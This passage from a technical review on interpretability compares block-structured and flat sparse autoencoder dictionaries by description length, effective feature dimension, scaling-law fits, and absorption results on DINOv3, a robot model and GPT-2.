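The result depends on the allowed error $\delta$, so Fel and colleagues chose it by testing how much error downstream tasks tolerate. They rounded DINOv3 activations more and more coarsely and passed them to linear probes trained on the original activations. Image classification and segmentation were essentially unaffected until the rounded activations retained only about 80 percent of the variance ($R^2 = 0.8$). Depth estimation was more sensitive and needed an $R^2$ of about 0.9 to keep 95 percent of its accuracy. They therefore allowed an error of 20 percent of a reference variance in the main analysis and repeated the analysis at 10, 5 and 1 percent.

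Choosing the allowed error by its effect on a task is much better than picking a number, but rounding may do much less harm than a dictionary even when both reconstructions have $R^2 = 0.8$. Rounding adds a little noise everywhere, while a sparse dictionary can reproduce the common parts of an activation and drop a rare one entirely. Running the probes on the dictionaries' own reconstructions would measure that harm directly.

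Variance is also an imperfect guide to what the model uses. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes a way round this for MolmoAct2, an open model that turns camera images, an instruction and the robot's state into movements. For an error $e$, the method computes

$$e\,\hat{F}\,e^\top, \qquad \hat{F} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n^\top g_n,$$

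where the row vector $g_n$ is the gradient of the model's log-likelihood for its action. An error in a direction that doesn't affect the action costs nothing. Dictionaries trained with this weighting had a lower $R^2$ than the ordinary ones but preserved the action likelihoods better.

Ayonrinde and colleagues had already allowed the tolerance to be set by a language model's loss, which can give a very different tolerance from one based on reconstruction error. In Dalili and Mahdavi's runs, a published GPT-2 SAE explained 99.1 percent of the variance and had a CE score of 98.0 percent. On Mistral-7B, the figures were 96.7 and 94.1 percent. An error tolerance of 20 percent would be very loose by that standard. Tightening it to 1 percent adds about 2.2 bits to every value whose variance is well above the limit, so the values would make up a larger share of the description length and the support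 a smaller one.

### The sweep on DINOv3

Across the 288 configurations described earlier, reconstruction improved whenever Fel and colleagues increased the number of blocks, the number of active blocks or the block size. Because a larger budget always improved reconstruction, they couldn't use it alone to choose a block size, so they used description length.

With the Grassmannian design and the 20 percent error, descriptions were shortest at block sizes of 2 to 4. At every number of blocks and every number of active blocks, at least one larger block size gave shorter descriptions than $b = 1$. The best block size tended to decrease as the dictionary widened.

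The results for the other two designs are less clear. For the version with free columns and a separate encoder, the best block size was 1, 2 or 3, depending on the setting. The flat dictionary therefore won in some settings, since it has a block size of 1, although Fel and colleagues summarise the result as a win for structure. The group-lasso version tolerated the largest blocks, but its residual took more bits to encode. All the minima are shallow and the grid is coarse, so Fel and colleagues treat the direction of the effect as reliable, but not any particular value of $b$.

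The free-column design deserves more attention than the main result because, like most SAEs, it has a separate encoder. The $b = 1$ case of the Grassmannian design must use its decoder as its encoder, a restriction few flat dictionaries in use have. So the clearest advantage for blocks is over an unusual flat baseline, and it shrinks when both block and flat dictionaries have separately learned encoders.

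### What the flat baseline had

Each curve in the description-length plots holds $G$ and $s$ fixed and varies only $b$. The flat baseline therefore has as many active units as the block dictionaries but fewer active dimensions, in addition to having fewer columns and less training compute, as described in the previous section. For example, with eight active units, the flat baseline has eight active dimensions, while a dictionary with blocks of four has 32.

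The support term, $\log_2\binom{G}{s}$, doesn't depend on $b$, so it's the same at every point on a curve. Fel and colleagues argue for blocks mainly from this term, comparing $s$ choices among $G$ blocks with $sb$ choices among $Gb$ columns. Their argument is correct when both dictionaries have the same number of columns and active dimensions, but it can't explain the plotted advantage of larger blocks. That advantage has to come from a smaller residual, which saves more bits than the values and dictionary add.

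The claim is still somewhat informative. If a block dictionary beats $b = 1$ at every setting of $G$ and $s$, then some block run also beats the best flat run in the Grassmannian grid. Description length accounts for the block run's extra columns and values, but not for its extra training compute.

The grid contains some fair comparisons. A flat dictionary with $G = 16{,}384$ and $s = 32$ has the same number of columns and active dimensions as 4,096 blocks of four with eight active. The set with 32,768 columns and 64 active dimensions, listed in the previous section, offers three more comparisons. Fel and colleagues don't report any of these comparisons in the text, but the support terms can be calculated. For the set with 32,768 columns, they are 664 bits for single columns, 330 for pairs, 164 for blocks of four and 81 for blocks of eight.

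The flat dictionary could make up some of this difference by reconstructing better. Suppose the reference variance is the average variance of one activation coordinate, and a block dictionary just reaches $R^2 = 0.8$. The formula then assigns its residual at most 384 bits, half a bit for each of the 768 coordinates. A perfect flat reconstruction would save at most 384 bits, while blocks of four save 500 on the support. To make up the remaining 116 bits, the flat dictionary's values would also have to take about 1.8 fewer bits each. Raising the explained variance from 80 to 85 percent, spread evenly across coordinates, is more realistic and would save about 74 bits.

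So an equal-width comparison on this measure would probably favour blocks more than the published plots do. In the pair with 16,384 columns, the support saving is only 250 bits, but 74 bits wouldn't cancel that either. This bound is calculated rather than measured. Fel and colleagues presumably have the trained dictionaries needed to check it.

Fel and colleagues found that the reconstruction advantage over $b = 1$ was largest in narrow dictionaries and shrank as $G$ grew. They attribute this to wider dictionaries being able to cover one concept with several small blocks. The support saving, however, grows with width. With 120 active dimensions and blocks of six, it would rise from 910 bits at 24,576 columns to about 1,450 bits at a million. Extending either trend that far would be a guess, because the grid spans three doublings of $G$ and a million columns is five doublings beyond its widest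 flat dictionary.

### How many dimensions a block uses

A block may not use all its coordinates, so its size doesn't show how many dimensions a concept has. Fel and colleagues measured the number of dimensions mainly with the stable rank, which divides a block's total variance by the variance along its strongest direction. A code spread evenly around a circle has a stable rank of 2. On DINOv3, the mean stable rank levelled off near 3 and stayed between 2 and 4, even when blocks had 16 coordinates. In their summary for Goodfire, they write that a block of 16 rarely exceeds a stable rank of 4 and suggest that this reflects the three-dimensional scenes behind the images.

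The number of active dimensions depends on the measure. They also computed the effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the variances, which gives more weight to weak directions than the stable rank does. At $b = 16$ it was 60 to 66 percent of the block size, or about ten dimensions, for the Grassmannian and free-column designs, and about 17 percent, or just under three, for the group-lasso design. The two measures can differ without either being wrong. If one direction carries a third of the variance and the other fifteen share the rest equally, the stable rank is exactly 3 and the effective rank is between 11 and 12.

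"Three-dimensional" therefore fairly describes blocks with a few strong directions, but many of these blocks also have a long tail of weaker ones. The tail could be real variation within the concept or unrelated concepts sharing the block, which Jerpelea and Ananthram observed in smaller blocks.

In the robot model, blocks of 16 had a mean stable rank of about 5.3, another sign that larger blocks don't use all their dimensions. The difference also suggests that the value near 3 is specific to DINOv3 rather than common to all neural networks.

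### How much depends on the coding scheme

The binomial formula for the support treats every set of active units as equally likely, which is far from true of real supports. If the columns of a flat dictionary always fired in the same groups of six, a coder that had learned the groups would send one label for each, and the 1,089 bits would fall to the block dictionary's 179. The other 910 bits allow the flat dictionary to combine columns in any way, and the formula includes them even when the columns fire only in fixed groups.

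Actual flat dictionaries presumably fall somewhere in between. Bhalla and colleagues found that columns which together span a shape tend to fire together, and a coder could exploit that. Ayonrinde and colleagues take a step in this direction by describing a coder that sends "bird" only after it has sent "animal". They point out that a group-sparse dictionary is a special case, where one signal switches on a whole subspace. But one could also use such a coder with a flat dictionary after training. The case for block training would then depend on whether it produces better groups, not just on whether groups take few bits to index.

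Accounting only for differences in how often units fire changes the comparison less. Suppose 1 percent of the units produce half of all activity, and the coder encodes each unit's on-off state with a code length based on its firing rate. In the running example, both supports then take about 27 percent fewer bits than with equal firing rates, roughly 803 for the flat dictionary and 134 for the block one. The difference in bits shrinks, but the ratio stays at six.

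The formulas for the values and the residual are estimates too. They give the number of bits for Gaussian values, which need more bits than any other distribution with the same variance. This biases the comparison against blocks that hold curves. For a ring with an allowed error of 1 percent, the Gaussian formula gives 6.7 bits for the two coordinates, but sending only the angle, which is all that varies, takes about 4.2.

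How Fel and colleagues evaluate the residual may matter more. Their original formula assigns zero bits to any direction whose variance is below $\delta$. Their calculations use the smoother version printed above, which agrees with the original when the variance is far above $\delta$. But a dictionary that just meets the error limit leaves a residual close to $\delta$ in many directions. If the residual is spread evenly, the original formula counts it as zero bits and the smooth version as 384. The smooth version therefore continues to assign fewer bits as reconstruction improves, even after the dictionary has reached the task's floor, and larger blocks reconstruct better at fixed $G$ and $s$. They had a sensible reason for adopting it, which was to keep the optimum from shifting abruptly as $\delta$ changes, but plots with the original formula would still be useful.

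A code built purely for compression can be shorter than any of these. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) reports sending GPT-2 small activations from an early layer at 150 bits per token, down from 12,288 uncompressed, with no increase in perplexity, using a learned model of which values are likely. Deeper layers needed more bits than early ones to reach the same perplexity. SASA's main configuration uses more than 150 bits for its support alone. But the compressed code isn't an explanation, so a short description can't be the only requirement. Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that a reader can understand each unit separately and then add up the results. Flat columns and whole blocks both satisfy this formally, because their contributions sum. The coordinates inside a block don't have to satisfy it, since a reader interprets them together.

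### Beyond DINOv3

The work on MolmoAct2 is the closest published replication, though it reports only reconstruction and not description length. Its flat baseline is signed and was trained with the same pipeline as the blocks, on the same roughly 52 million activations from 45,344 robot episodes. In some comparisons, the baseline also has about the same width and number of active dimensions as the blocks, with 63 active columns against 21 blocks of three. The DINOv3 plots lack this match. In the matched MolmoAct2 comparisons, single blocks were more informative about the robot's state than single columns and had a larger effect on its movements.

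But the choice of unit matters again when counting results. In one experiment, the researchers looked for the smallest set of features that would redirect the robot's reach from one object to another. At an early layer, this took an average of 2.15 blocks or 3.50 flat columns, and the chosen features reproduced similar shares of the full effect (83.8 and 81.9 percent). Blocks do better if the budget is the number of features, but the flat dictionary does better if it is the number of columns, because the block edits used about 6.5 dimensions compared with 3.5.

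No comparable study exists for language models. Dalili and Mahdavi report CE scores, explained variance and several measures of interpretability for SASA, but no description lengths. The rough GPT-2 totals above suggest an advantage for the flat dictionary. This doesn't contradict the DINOv3 study. SASA has a separate encoder and uses blocks of six, and the DINOv3 design with a separate encoder did best with smaller blocks, sometimes of size 1. Blocks of two might work better for SASA. At the same width and 120 active dimensions, SASA with blocks of two scored 99.0 percent using about 1,440 bits for support and values, but TopK scored 99.2 percent using 963.

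Properly testing whether the advantage on image patches carries over to text would take very little compute. The estimator needs only the firing rates and the variances of the codes and residual, which come from running trained dictionaries on held-out activations. The test could use the existing GPT-2 dictionaries, with the allowed error set by next-token loss.

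## Fitting and comparing scaling laws

The comparisons so far use dictionaries far below frontier scale, and a winner at 25,000 columns may lose at a million. To predict what happens at larger sizes, researchers fit a scaling law. They train a series of dictionaries of increasing width, fit a curve to the errors and extend it. The usual form is

$$L(m) = A\,m^{-a} + e,$$

where $L$ is the reconstruction error at width $m$. The exponent $a$ sets how fast the error falls as the dictionary widens, the constant $A$ sets its level, and the floor $e$ is the part that extra width doesn't remove. A block dictionary could improve on a flat one in any of these numbers. A better constant gives the same percentage advantage at every size, while a better exponent gives an advantage that keeps growing.

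### Width and sparsity in one formula

In 2024, Gao and colleagues fitted width and sparsity together for flat TopK dictionaries that they had trained to convergence on GPT-4 activations. With $k$ for the number of active columns, their fit is

$$L(m,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26\ln k \,-\, 0.017\ln m \,-\, 0.042\,\ln k\,\ln m} + e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085\ln k}.$$

The error is a fraction of the error one would get by always predicting the mean activation. The second exponential is the floor, which they call the irreducible loss. At a fixed $k$, the first is a power law in $m$ with exponent $0.017 + 0.042\ln k$, so extra width helps more when more columns may be active. For two sparsity levels, the formula gives:

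| Active columns $k$ | Exponent $a$ | Floor $e$ | Error at 1 million columns | Error at 16.8 million columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.163 | 0.199 | 0.356 | 0.299 |
| 128 | 0.221 | 0.177 | 0.277 | 0.231 |

In the widest case with $k = 32$, the floor makes up two thirds of the error. Because of the floor, the total error falls only about as fast as $m^{-0.063}$ between 1 million and 16.8 million columns, and a plain power law fitted to those sizes would give an exponent less than half the true one. Exponents from fits with and without a floor are therefore not comparable.

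Gao and colleagues did not initially expect a floor, but including one improved their fits substantially. They suggest that activations may contain structure other than sparse directions, or unstructured noise, whose error would barely fall as the dictionary widens. The floor describes only the widths they trained, since an infinitely wide dictionary can reconstruct everything with one active column. It may still be the most interesting term for block dictionaries, which could lower it if it comes from curved features that flat dictionaries handle badly, but probably not if it comes from noise.

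The formula holds only for small $k$, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches $d$. It also applies to only one language model. At $k = 32$, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and their scaling exponents were worse. A scaling comparison of flat and block dictionaries therefore has to use the same language model for both.

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) later fitted scaling laws for TopK dictionaries trained on text embeddings, single vectors that each summarise the abstract of a scientific paper. With 16 active columns, the error was $0.61\,m^{-0.12}$ for astronomy abstracts and $0.67\,m^{-0.13}$ for computer science ones. The GPT-4 formula gives a similar exponent of 0.133 at $k = 16$, but the match is probably a coincidence, because the embedding fits have no floor. As a function of training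 compute, the embedding error fell with an exponent of 0.11 at $k = 16$ and 0.16 at $k = 64$, so more active columns also steepened the curve for embeddings. Few such fits had been published by the start of 2025. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) cites only Gao and colleagues and a 2024 Anthropic update by Jack Lindsey and others in its passage on sparse autoencoders.

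### Where the extra columns go

The extra columns in a wider dictionary may represent rarer concepts or divide a common one more finely, and an error curve doesn't show which. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats this as an allocation problem, adapting a model that Ari Brill developed for neural networks in general.

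Their setup has many features, where feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens. They assume that every column serves a single feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The total loss then splits into separate parts, and training comes down to choosing how many columns $m_i$ each feature gets:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_i p_i\,L_i(m_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i m_i = m.$$

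$L_i(m_i)$ is the loss on feature $i$ when it has $m_i$ columns. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are convenient but false in practice, because feature absorption violates the first and superposition violates the second.

The simplest case has only on-or-off features. One column removes all the reconstruction error on such a feature, so the best dictionary gives one column to each of the $m$ most common features. If frequencies follow a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the remaining features contribute a loss proportional to $m^{-\alpha}$. The scaling exponent then reflects how quickly features become rare.

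Now suppose that every feature is a manifold, such as the ring of months, and that its loss falls gradually, as $m_i^{-\beta}$. The best allocation makes the next column equally valuable everywhere, which gives

$$m_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-q}, \qquad q = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}.$$

What happens as the dictionary grows depends on whether $q$ is below or above 1.

- If $\alpha < \beta$, then $q < 1$ and most columns go to the long tail of rarer features. The loss falls as $m^{-\alpha}$, and the number of features covered grows in proportion to $m$.
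- If $\beta < \alpha$, then $q > 1$ and each common feature keeps a fixed share of the columns however wide the dictionary gets. The loss falls as $m^{-\beta}$, and the number of features covered grows only as $m^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$.

Michaud and colleagues call the second regime pathological. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a tenfold wider dictionary covers only five times as many features. With rough values for the constants, a million columns would cover about 7,500 features, and the most common feature alone would take about a third of the columns. Even in a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were on-or-off, a dictionary with 100 million columns found just 3 million features.

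Even in the harmless regime, the dictionary wastes some columns. By the same algebra, the ratio of features to columns is $1 - q$. For rings, the squared error falls as the inverse square of the number of columns, so $\beta = 2$, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ the dictionary covers half as many features as it has columns. If $\beta$ is only slightly above $\alpha$, such as 0.6 when $\alpha$ is 0.5, the dictionary covers one feature for every 16 columns.

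The loss exponent is $\alpha$ in one regime and $\beta$ in the other, so a scaling curve that fits well doesn't show which regime applies. The exponent of 0.163 at $k = 32$ on GPT-4 could reflect how fast concepts become rare or how slowly extra columns improve the fit to a few common manifolds. The exponent increases with $k$, which is hard to explain if it reflects concept rarity, because the frequency of concepts in text doesn't depend on how many columns a dictionary may activate.

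### Are real dictionaries in the pathological regime?

Michaud and colleagues leave this question open because neither exponent is known. To estimate $\alpha$, they ranked the columns of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often each fires. Between the 100th and the 10,000th column, the firing rate fell with a slope of −0.74 in the SAE with 16,000 columns and −0.57 in the one with 32,000. They interpret these slopes as an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7.

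That reading looks like a slip, because their definition makes the slope $-(1+\alpha)$, which puts $\alpha$ between −0.43 and −0.26. Taken at face value, a negative $\alpha$ implies the harmless regime for any positive $\beta$. But a negative $\alpha$ can't hold for an infinite list of features, because their frequencies would add up to infinity, so the true curve must steepen further down the list. Columns are also not features, and a common manifold tiled by many columns would flatten the measured slope. Their other guess, which they call highly speculative, takes $\alpha$ from language model scaling laws and gives 0.07 or 0.34.

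To estimate $\beta$, they trained SAEs on single synthetic shapes. On a circle, the loss of a ReLU SAE kept falling until the SAE had dozens of columns for the circle. On hollow spheres of higher dimension, the loss was still falling at 10,000 columns, with a slope of about 0.05 for dimensions six to eight.

However, this loss includes the $L_1$ penalty, so its slope doesn't measure reconstruction error alone. With their penalty weight of 0.1, a six-dimensional unit sphere has a loss of about 0.19 when the columns form a basis, and about 0.10 when every sample has a column pointing exactly at it. Tiling can therefore at most halve the loss, and most of that reduction is in the penalty. Because TopK dictionaries have no penalty, we can infer little about them from a $\beta$ of 0.05.

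The strongest evidence against the pathological regime comes from shapes whose points vary in distance from the origin, as they would if a concept could be present weakly or strongly. When Michaud and colleagues let the radius range from 0.5 to 2, both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs stopped improving after about two columns per dimension. A plain basis needs that many when codes can't be negative, because each direction and its opposite need separate columns. Michaud and colleagues consider this geometry more realistic, and the result suggests that manifolds may do little harm to SAE scaling.

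A likely reason is that these SAEs switch columns on with fixed thresholds. A column that fires within 20 degrees of its direction at radius 1 needs a threshold of 0.94. With the same threshold, it fires within 62 degrees at radius 2 and never fires at radius 0.9. It therefore can't cover a narrow slice reliably. TopK ranks columns against one another, and scaling an activation doesn't change the ranking, so this obstacle to tiling may not apply to TopK.

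Real dictionaries offer some indirect evidence of whether columns tile manifolds, because if many columns tiled one manifold, each should have a close neighbour. In SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Michaud and colleagues found no large group of columns with near-identical neighbours. A few SAEs had 10 to 100 columns with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to another column. In the one they inspected, every such neighbour was dead, and many of the live columns fired on single digits or letters. They wonder whether the SAE had begun to tile something there before the duplicates died. An SAE on the image model Inception-v1 had many more close pairs, but these may be plain duplicates, which an $L_1$ penalty hardly discourages.

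This test is much better at detecting rings than higher-dimensional features. If a hundred columns are spread around a ring, neighbours have a cosine above 0.99. But a thousand columns scattered over a six-dimensional sphere are typically about 20 degrees from their nearest neighbour, a cosine of 0.94, so the test would miss them. The lack of near-copies therefore makes fine tiling of rings unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against tiling of features with six or more dimensions.

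### The covering bound as a scaling law

Dalili and Mahdavi's lower bound from the opening section describes the same tiling geometrically. With at most $k < r$ active columns, a dictionary needs at least $C(t/\varepsilon)^{(r-k)/k}$ columns to represent a feature of dimension $r$ and radius $t$ with error $\varepsilon$.

The bound follows from comparing areas. Any $k$ columns span at most $k$ dimensions, and the points of the feature's sphere within $\varepsilon$ of that span form a band whose area is at most proportional to $(\varepsilon/t)^{r-k}$. The active columns can be chosen from the $N$ available in at most $kN^k$ ways, so there are at most $kN^k$ bands. Together the bands must cover a patch of fixed area, so $N^k$ must grow at least as fast as $(t/\varepsilon)^{r-k}$. Taking the $k$-th root gives the bound.

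Turned around, the bound limits how fast the squared error can fall as a feature gets more columns. It caps the allocation model's $\beta$, measured on reconstruction error alone, at $2k/(r-k)$. (The theorem is about the worst-placed point, but the same area argument works for the average.) For a six-dimensional feature:

| Active columns $k$ | Exponent $(r-k)/k$ | Columns needed to halve the error | Highest possible $\beta$ |
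|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 32 times as many | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 times | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 times | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.4 times | 4 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.15 times | 10 |
| 6 | 0 | none, a basis is exact | no limit |

If $\alpha$ is 0.5, only the first row forces the dictionary into the pathological regime. Allowing a second active column raises the cap on $\beta$ to 1. So the number of dimensions matters less than how many active columns the dictionary can use for the feature.

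Dalili and Mahdavi tested this with TopK on synthetic data. Each sample combined four of 256 features, whose dimensions ranged from 1 to 16, in a 768-dimensional space. All the dictionaries had 4,096 columns. With 64 active columns, TopK used about two columns per dimension across feature sizes, with 8.1 for four-dimensional features and 31.8 for sixteen-dimensional ones. This is the same basis solution that Michaud and colleagues saw.

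With 32 active columns, features of up to twelve dimensions still got roughly two columns per dimension, but the sixteen-dimensional ones were spread over 647 columns on average, and the dictionary still explained only 47 percent of their variance. Assuming the dimensions were evenly spread, four features needed 34 active columns on average, slightly more than the 32 available. Nearly all of the shortage affected the largest features. Splitting appeared suddenly once the features needed more active columns than the budget allowed, much as the bound's change at $k = r$ would suggest.

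SASA, with blocks of eight and the same 32 active dimensions, covered the sixteen-dimensional features with 2.1 blocks and explained 83 percent of their variance. Blocks helped on these features, which were the largest, but SASA did worse than TopK on one-dimensional features (91.6 percent against 99.6) and on twelve-dimensional ones (84.1 against 94.3).

On GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi took 726 temporal components from an SAE's reconstructions and approximated each with a single temporal column, chosen from a pool of increasing size. The largest error fell slowly as the pool grew. They estimate that the feature has about ten dimensions. With that many dimensions, the bound's slope implies that a tenfold larger pool could cut the error by about 23 percent. But the experiment allowed only one active column, while the SAE had dozens per token and could use several to represent a date.

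Whether training pushes a dictionary towards one active column per feature is a separate question. The first version of the paper claimed that the $L_1$ objective converges to a full tiling with about $(t/\lambda)^{r-1}$ columns, where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. The current version keeps only the weaker result from the opening section, that an extra column can lower the loss. Neither claim covers TopK, which has no penalty to lower. But TopK fixes the number of active columns, so a column that replaces two others frees a place for another concept. This could create a similar pressure, though nobody has proved it.

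### A better exponent or only a better constant

These results say when a block dictionary should scale better. Suppose every feature has $r$ dimensions and each block is large enough to hold one. A block then removes the whole error on a feature at once, which is the on-or-off case again with $m/b$ units in place of $m$. The loss falls as

$$(m/b)^{-\alpha} = b^{\alpha}\,m^{-\alpha}.$$

Block size therefore affects only the constant, and the question is what the flat dictionary does with the same features.

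If the flat dictionary learns a basis with two non-negative columns per dimension, its loss is proportional to $(2r)^{\alpha} m^{-\alpha}$, with the same exponent as the block dictionary's loss. With $\alpha = 0.163$, a block dictionary with $b = r$ has 11 percent less error than this flat dictionary, but the same error as a flat dictionary with signed codes. If most features have one dimension and each occupies its own block of four, the block dictionary has 25 percent more error than a signed flat one. Its error would be somewhat lower if unrelated features shared blocks, but the blocks would be harder to interpret.

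If the flat dictionary tiles its manifolds but $\alpha < \beta$, blocks again change only the constant. They improve the exponent when $\beta < \alpha$, because the flat dictionary's loss then falls as $m^{-\beta}$ and the block dictionary's as $m^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, ten times as many columns would cut the flat dictionary's loss by 11 percent and the block dictionary's by 68 percent.

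So a structured dictionary can have a better exponent only if features with many dimensions are common and the flat dictionary can use only a few active columns for each. A better constant seems more likely, since Michaud and colleagues got plain bases whenever the radius varied, and TopK learned them whenever it had enough active columns. The DINOv3 sweep also suggests this, because the reconstruction advantage of larger blocks shrank as the dictionaries widened, and a better exponent would have made it grow.

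Blocks that are too small could even scale worse than a flat dictionary. With $k$ active dimensions in $k/b$ blocks, the same area argument gives an exponent of $b(r-k)/k$, which is $b$ times the flat one, because $k$ single columns can combine in many more ways than $k/b$ blocks. To halve the error on a six-dimensional feature with two active dimensions, a flat dictionary needs at least 4 times as many columns, but one where both dimensions must come from the same block of two needs at least 16 times as many. Both figures are lower bounds, so they don't prove that the flat dictionary scales better, but they do show that blocks have no automatic advantage when $b < r$.

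A different dictionary design could change the exponent. At 128 active columns, Gao and colleagues found a steeper curve for TopK than for ReLU SAEs, although both are flat and have the same number of columns. They interpolated between ReLU runs because ReLU SAEs can't hit a target sparsity exactly. No theorem predicted this difference, so the allocation model shouldn't rule out a better exponent for blocks.

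### Compute-equivalent gain

A 5 percent reduction in error is hard to judge without knowing how much compute the baseline would need to achieve it. Compute-equivalent gain expresses the reduction as the factor by which the baseline's compute must grow to reach the other method's score.

The GPT-4 formula gives a flat dictionary with a million columns and 32 active an error of 0.356. If a block dictionary with the same compute reached 0.340, the flat dictionary would have to reduce its error above the floor of 0.199 from 0.157 to 0.141 to match it. With an exponent of 0.163, that takes 1.9 times the width. The tokens needed for convergence on GPT-4 grow as $m^{0.65}$, where $m$ is the width, so the dictionary's own training compute grows as $m^{1.65}$. The flat dictionary would therefore need about 2.9 times the training compute to lower its error by less than 5 percent.

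The conversion becomes unstable near the floor, so a gain reported without an interval can be badly misleading. To reach an error of 0.25, the flat dictionary would need about 1,000 times the width, or about 2,600 times if the true floor were 5 percent higher. Below the floor, no width suffices and the gain has no finite value.

Gao and colleagues use a related measure of the language model's behaviour. With their 16-million-column dictionary in place, GPT-4's next-token loss matched that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same dictionary has a CE score of 98.2 percent. They argue that this score looks so high because zeroing the activations damages the model so severely that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

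When the exponents differ, the gain changes with scale, and a dictionary that starts behind can overtake. Suppose that at some reference budget a block dictionary has 10 percent more error than a flat one, but its error falls with compute at an exponent that is better by 0.01. Ignoring floors, the block dictionary catches up when compute has grown by a factor $C$ with

$$C^{0.01} = 1.1, \qquad C = 1.1^{100} \approx 14{,}000.$$

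More generally, the factor is $(1+h)^{1/\Delta}$ for a handicap $h$ and an exponent advantage $\Delta$:

| Handicap at the reference budget | $\Delta = 0.01$ | $\Delta = 0.02$ | $\Delta = 0.05$ | $\Delta = 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 130 | 11 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 14,000 | 120 | 6.7 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 83 million | 9,100 | 38 | 6.2 |

Training a million-column dictionary on Gemma 2 9B took roughly 900 times the compute of training the largest block dictionary on a language model. Over that range, an exponent advantage of 0.01 would not make up for a 10 percent handicap, but an advantage of 0.02 would more than make up for it. The handicap has to be measured at a stated compute budget, because the constant $A$ depends on the units of compute.

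### Fitting both families

A fair fit treats the flat dictionary as the $b = 1$ member of a single family and trains every member with the same code, tuning the learning rate separately for each block size. With $n$ for training tokens and $k = sb$ for active dimensions, a reasonable form is

$$L = e_{k,b} + A_{k,b}\,m^{-a_{k,b}} + B_{k,b}\,n^{-c_{k,b}},$$

where the subscripts mean that each combination of $k$ and $b$ has its own numbers. The runs need to vary all four quantities. Varying width alone would mix up a dictionary that is too narrow with one that has seen too few tokens, and fixing $k$ would hide the dependence on sparsity that the GPT-4 fit found.

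The largest runs should stay out of the fit. If the series goes up to a million columns, one can fit the curves on widths up to 262,144 and predict the two widest sizes. This can be done once with the same exponent for both families and once with separate exponents. If the shared exponent predicts the held-out runs as well as the separate ones do, the data give no reason to believe that blocks scale better.

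The fitted curves then give the best mix of width and tokens for each budget, and the compute-equivalent gain is calculated from these. The interval for the gain comes from resampling the runs with replacement, refitting both families and recomputing the gain about a thousand times. In some resamples, the flat dictionary's error floor will be above the block dictionary's error. Those resamples count as infinite gains, so the interval may have only a lower bound, such as "at least 3".

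Suppose that repeated runs scatter by 1 percent in the part of the error above the floor, that the exponent is near 0.163, and that each family has seven widths from 16,384 to about a million. If the floors were known, the standard error of the difference between the two exponents would be 0.004. It rises to 0.04 if each floor must be fitted to the same seven runs, because a higher floor with a steeper exponent gives almost the same curve. Extending the series to 16.8 million columns reduces it to 0.013. A study of this size could easily establish a 10 percent difference in error at the widths it trains, but it could not detect an exponent advantage of 0.01. The gain at the largest trained budget is therefore a safer main result than the exponent.

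Next-token loss needs its own fitted curve alongside the one for reconstruction error, because the relation between the two depends on the dictionary's design. At a fixed sparsity, Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between reconstruction error and the damage to the language model's predictions. But TopK dictionaries did less damage than other flat SAEs at the same reconstruction error, and block-structured dictionaries may follow a different relation.

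A scaling law that includes a structural variable may have no optimum in that variable at a fixed number of FLOPs. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) found this for mixture-of-experts language models, which run only some of their parameters on each token. It fitted a law that includes the share of parameters left idle, and at fixed FLOPs the predicted loss kept falling up to the sparsest setting in the data (98.5 percent idle). An optimum appeared only when the budget was hardware time, because very sparse models use processors less efficiently. A fit over block sizes could have the same problem. If the best $b$ is the largest or smallest one tried, the grid has to be extended before that size can be called optimal, and the budget should include measured hours as well as FLOPs.

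No published block dictionary appears to have a fit of this kind. Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA at three widths and compared absorption across them, but they did not fit a curve to the error. Their results allow a rough check using the number of active dimensions instead. In the GPT-2 table of the previous section, SASA's shortfall from a perfect CE score is 3.0 to 3.5 times TopK's at every number of active dimensions. SASA therefore seems to have a worse constant and about the same exponent, but TopK's smallest shortfall is only 0.2 points, so rounding alone could change the ratio at that point by a quarter.

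The DINOv3 grid is the easiest place to start fitting a scaling law for width. For block sizes up to four, it covers enough widths for a first estimate of how the error falls as width grows, but three doublings are too few to estimate the exponent separately from the error floor.

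## Results on downstream measures at matched budgets

At equal width and equal active dimensions, the best flat dictionary always reconstructs activations at least as well as the best block dictionary. So apart from shorter descriptions, any advantage of blocks must come from making a trained dictionary more useful for finding a concept, reading its value, describing it, or changing the model's behaviour. The matched tests of these uses on a language model come from SASA, and Fel and colleagues ran related tests on vision models.

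### SASA against three flat dictionaries

The main GPT-2 comparison of Dalili and Mahdavi sets SASA against three flat dictionaries with the same 24,576 columns, 120 active dimensions and number of training tokens. The figures are percentages, averaged over three seeds:

| Measure | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE score (higher is better) | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 98.7 |
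| First-letter absorption, mean (lower is better) | 21.7 | 25.3 | 37.5 | 11.3 |
| First-letter absorption, full | 22.8 | 21.4 | 35.0 | 8.7 |
| Family absorption, mean | 52.7 | 55.2 | 46.4 | 23.9 |
| Family absorption, full | 25.0 | 29.6 | 25.2 | 10.9 |
| Member prediction (higher is better) | under 69 | 68.9 | under 69 | 86.2 |
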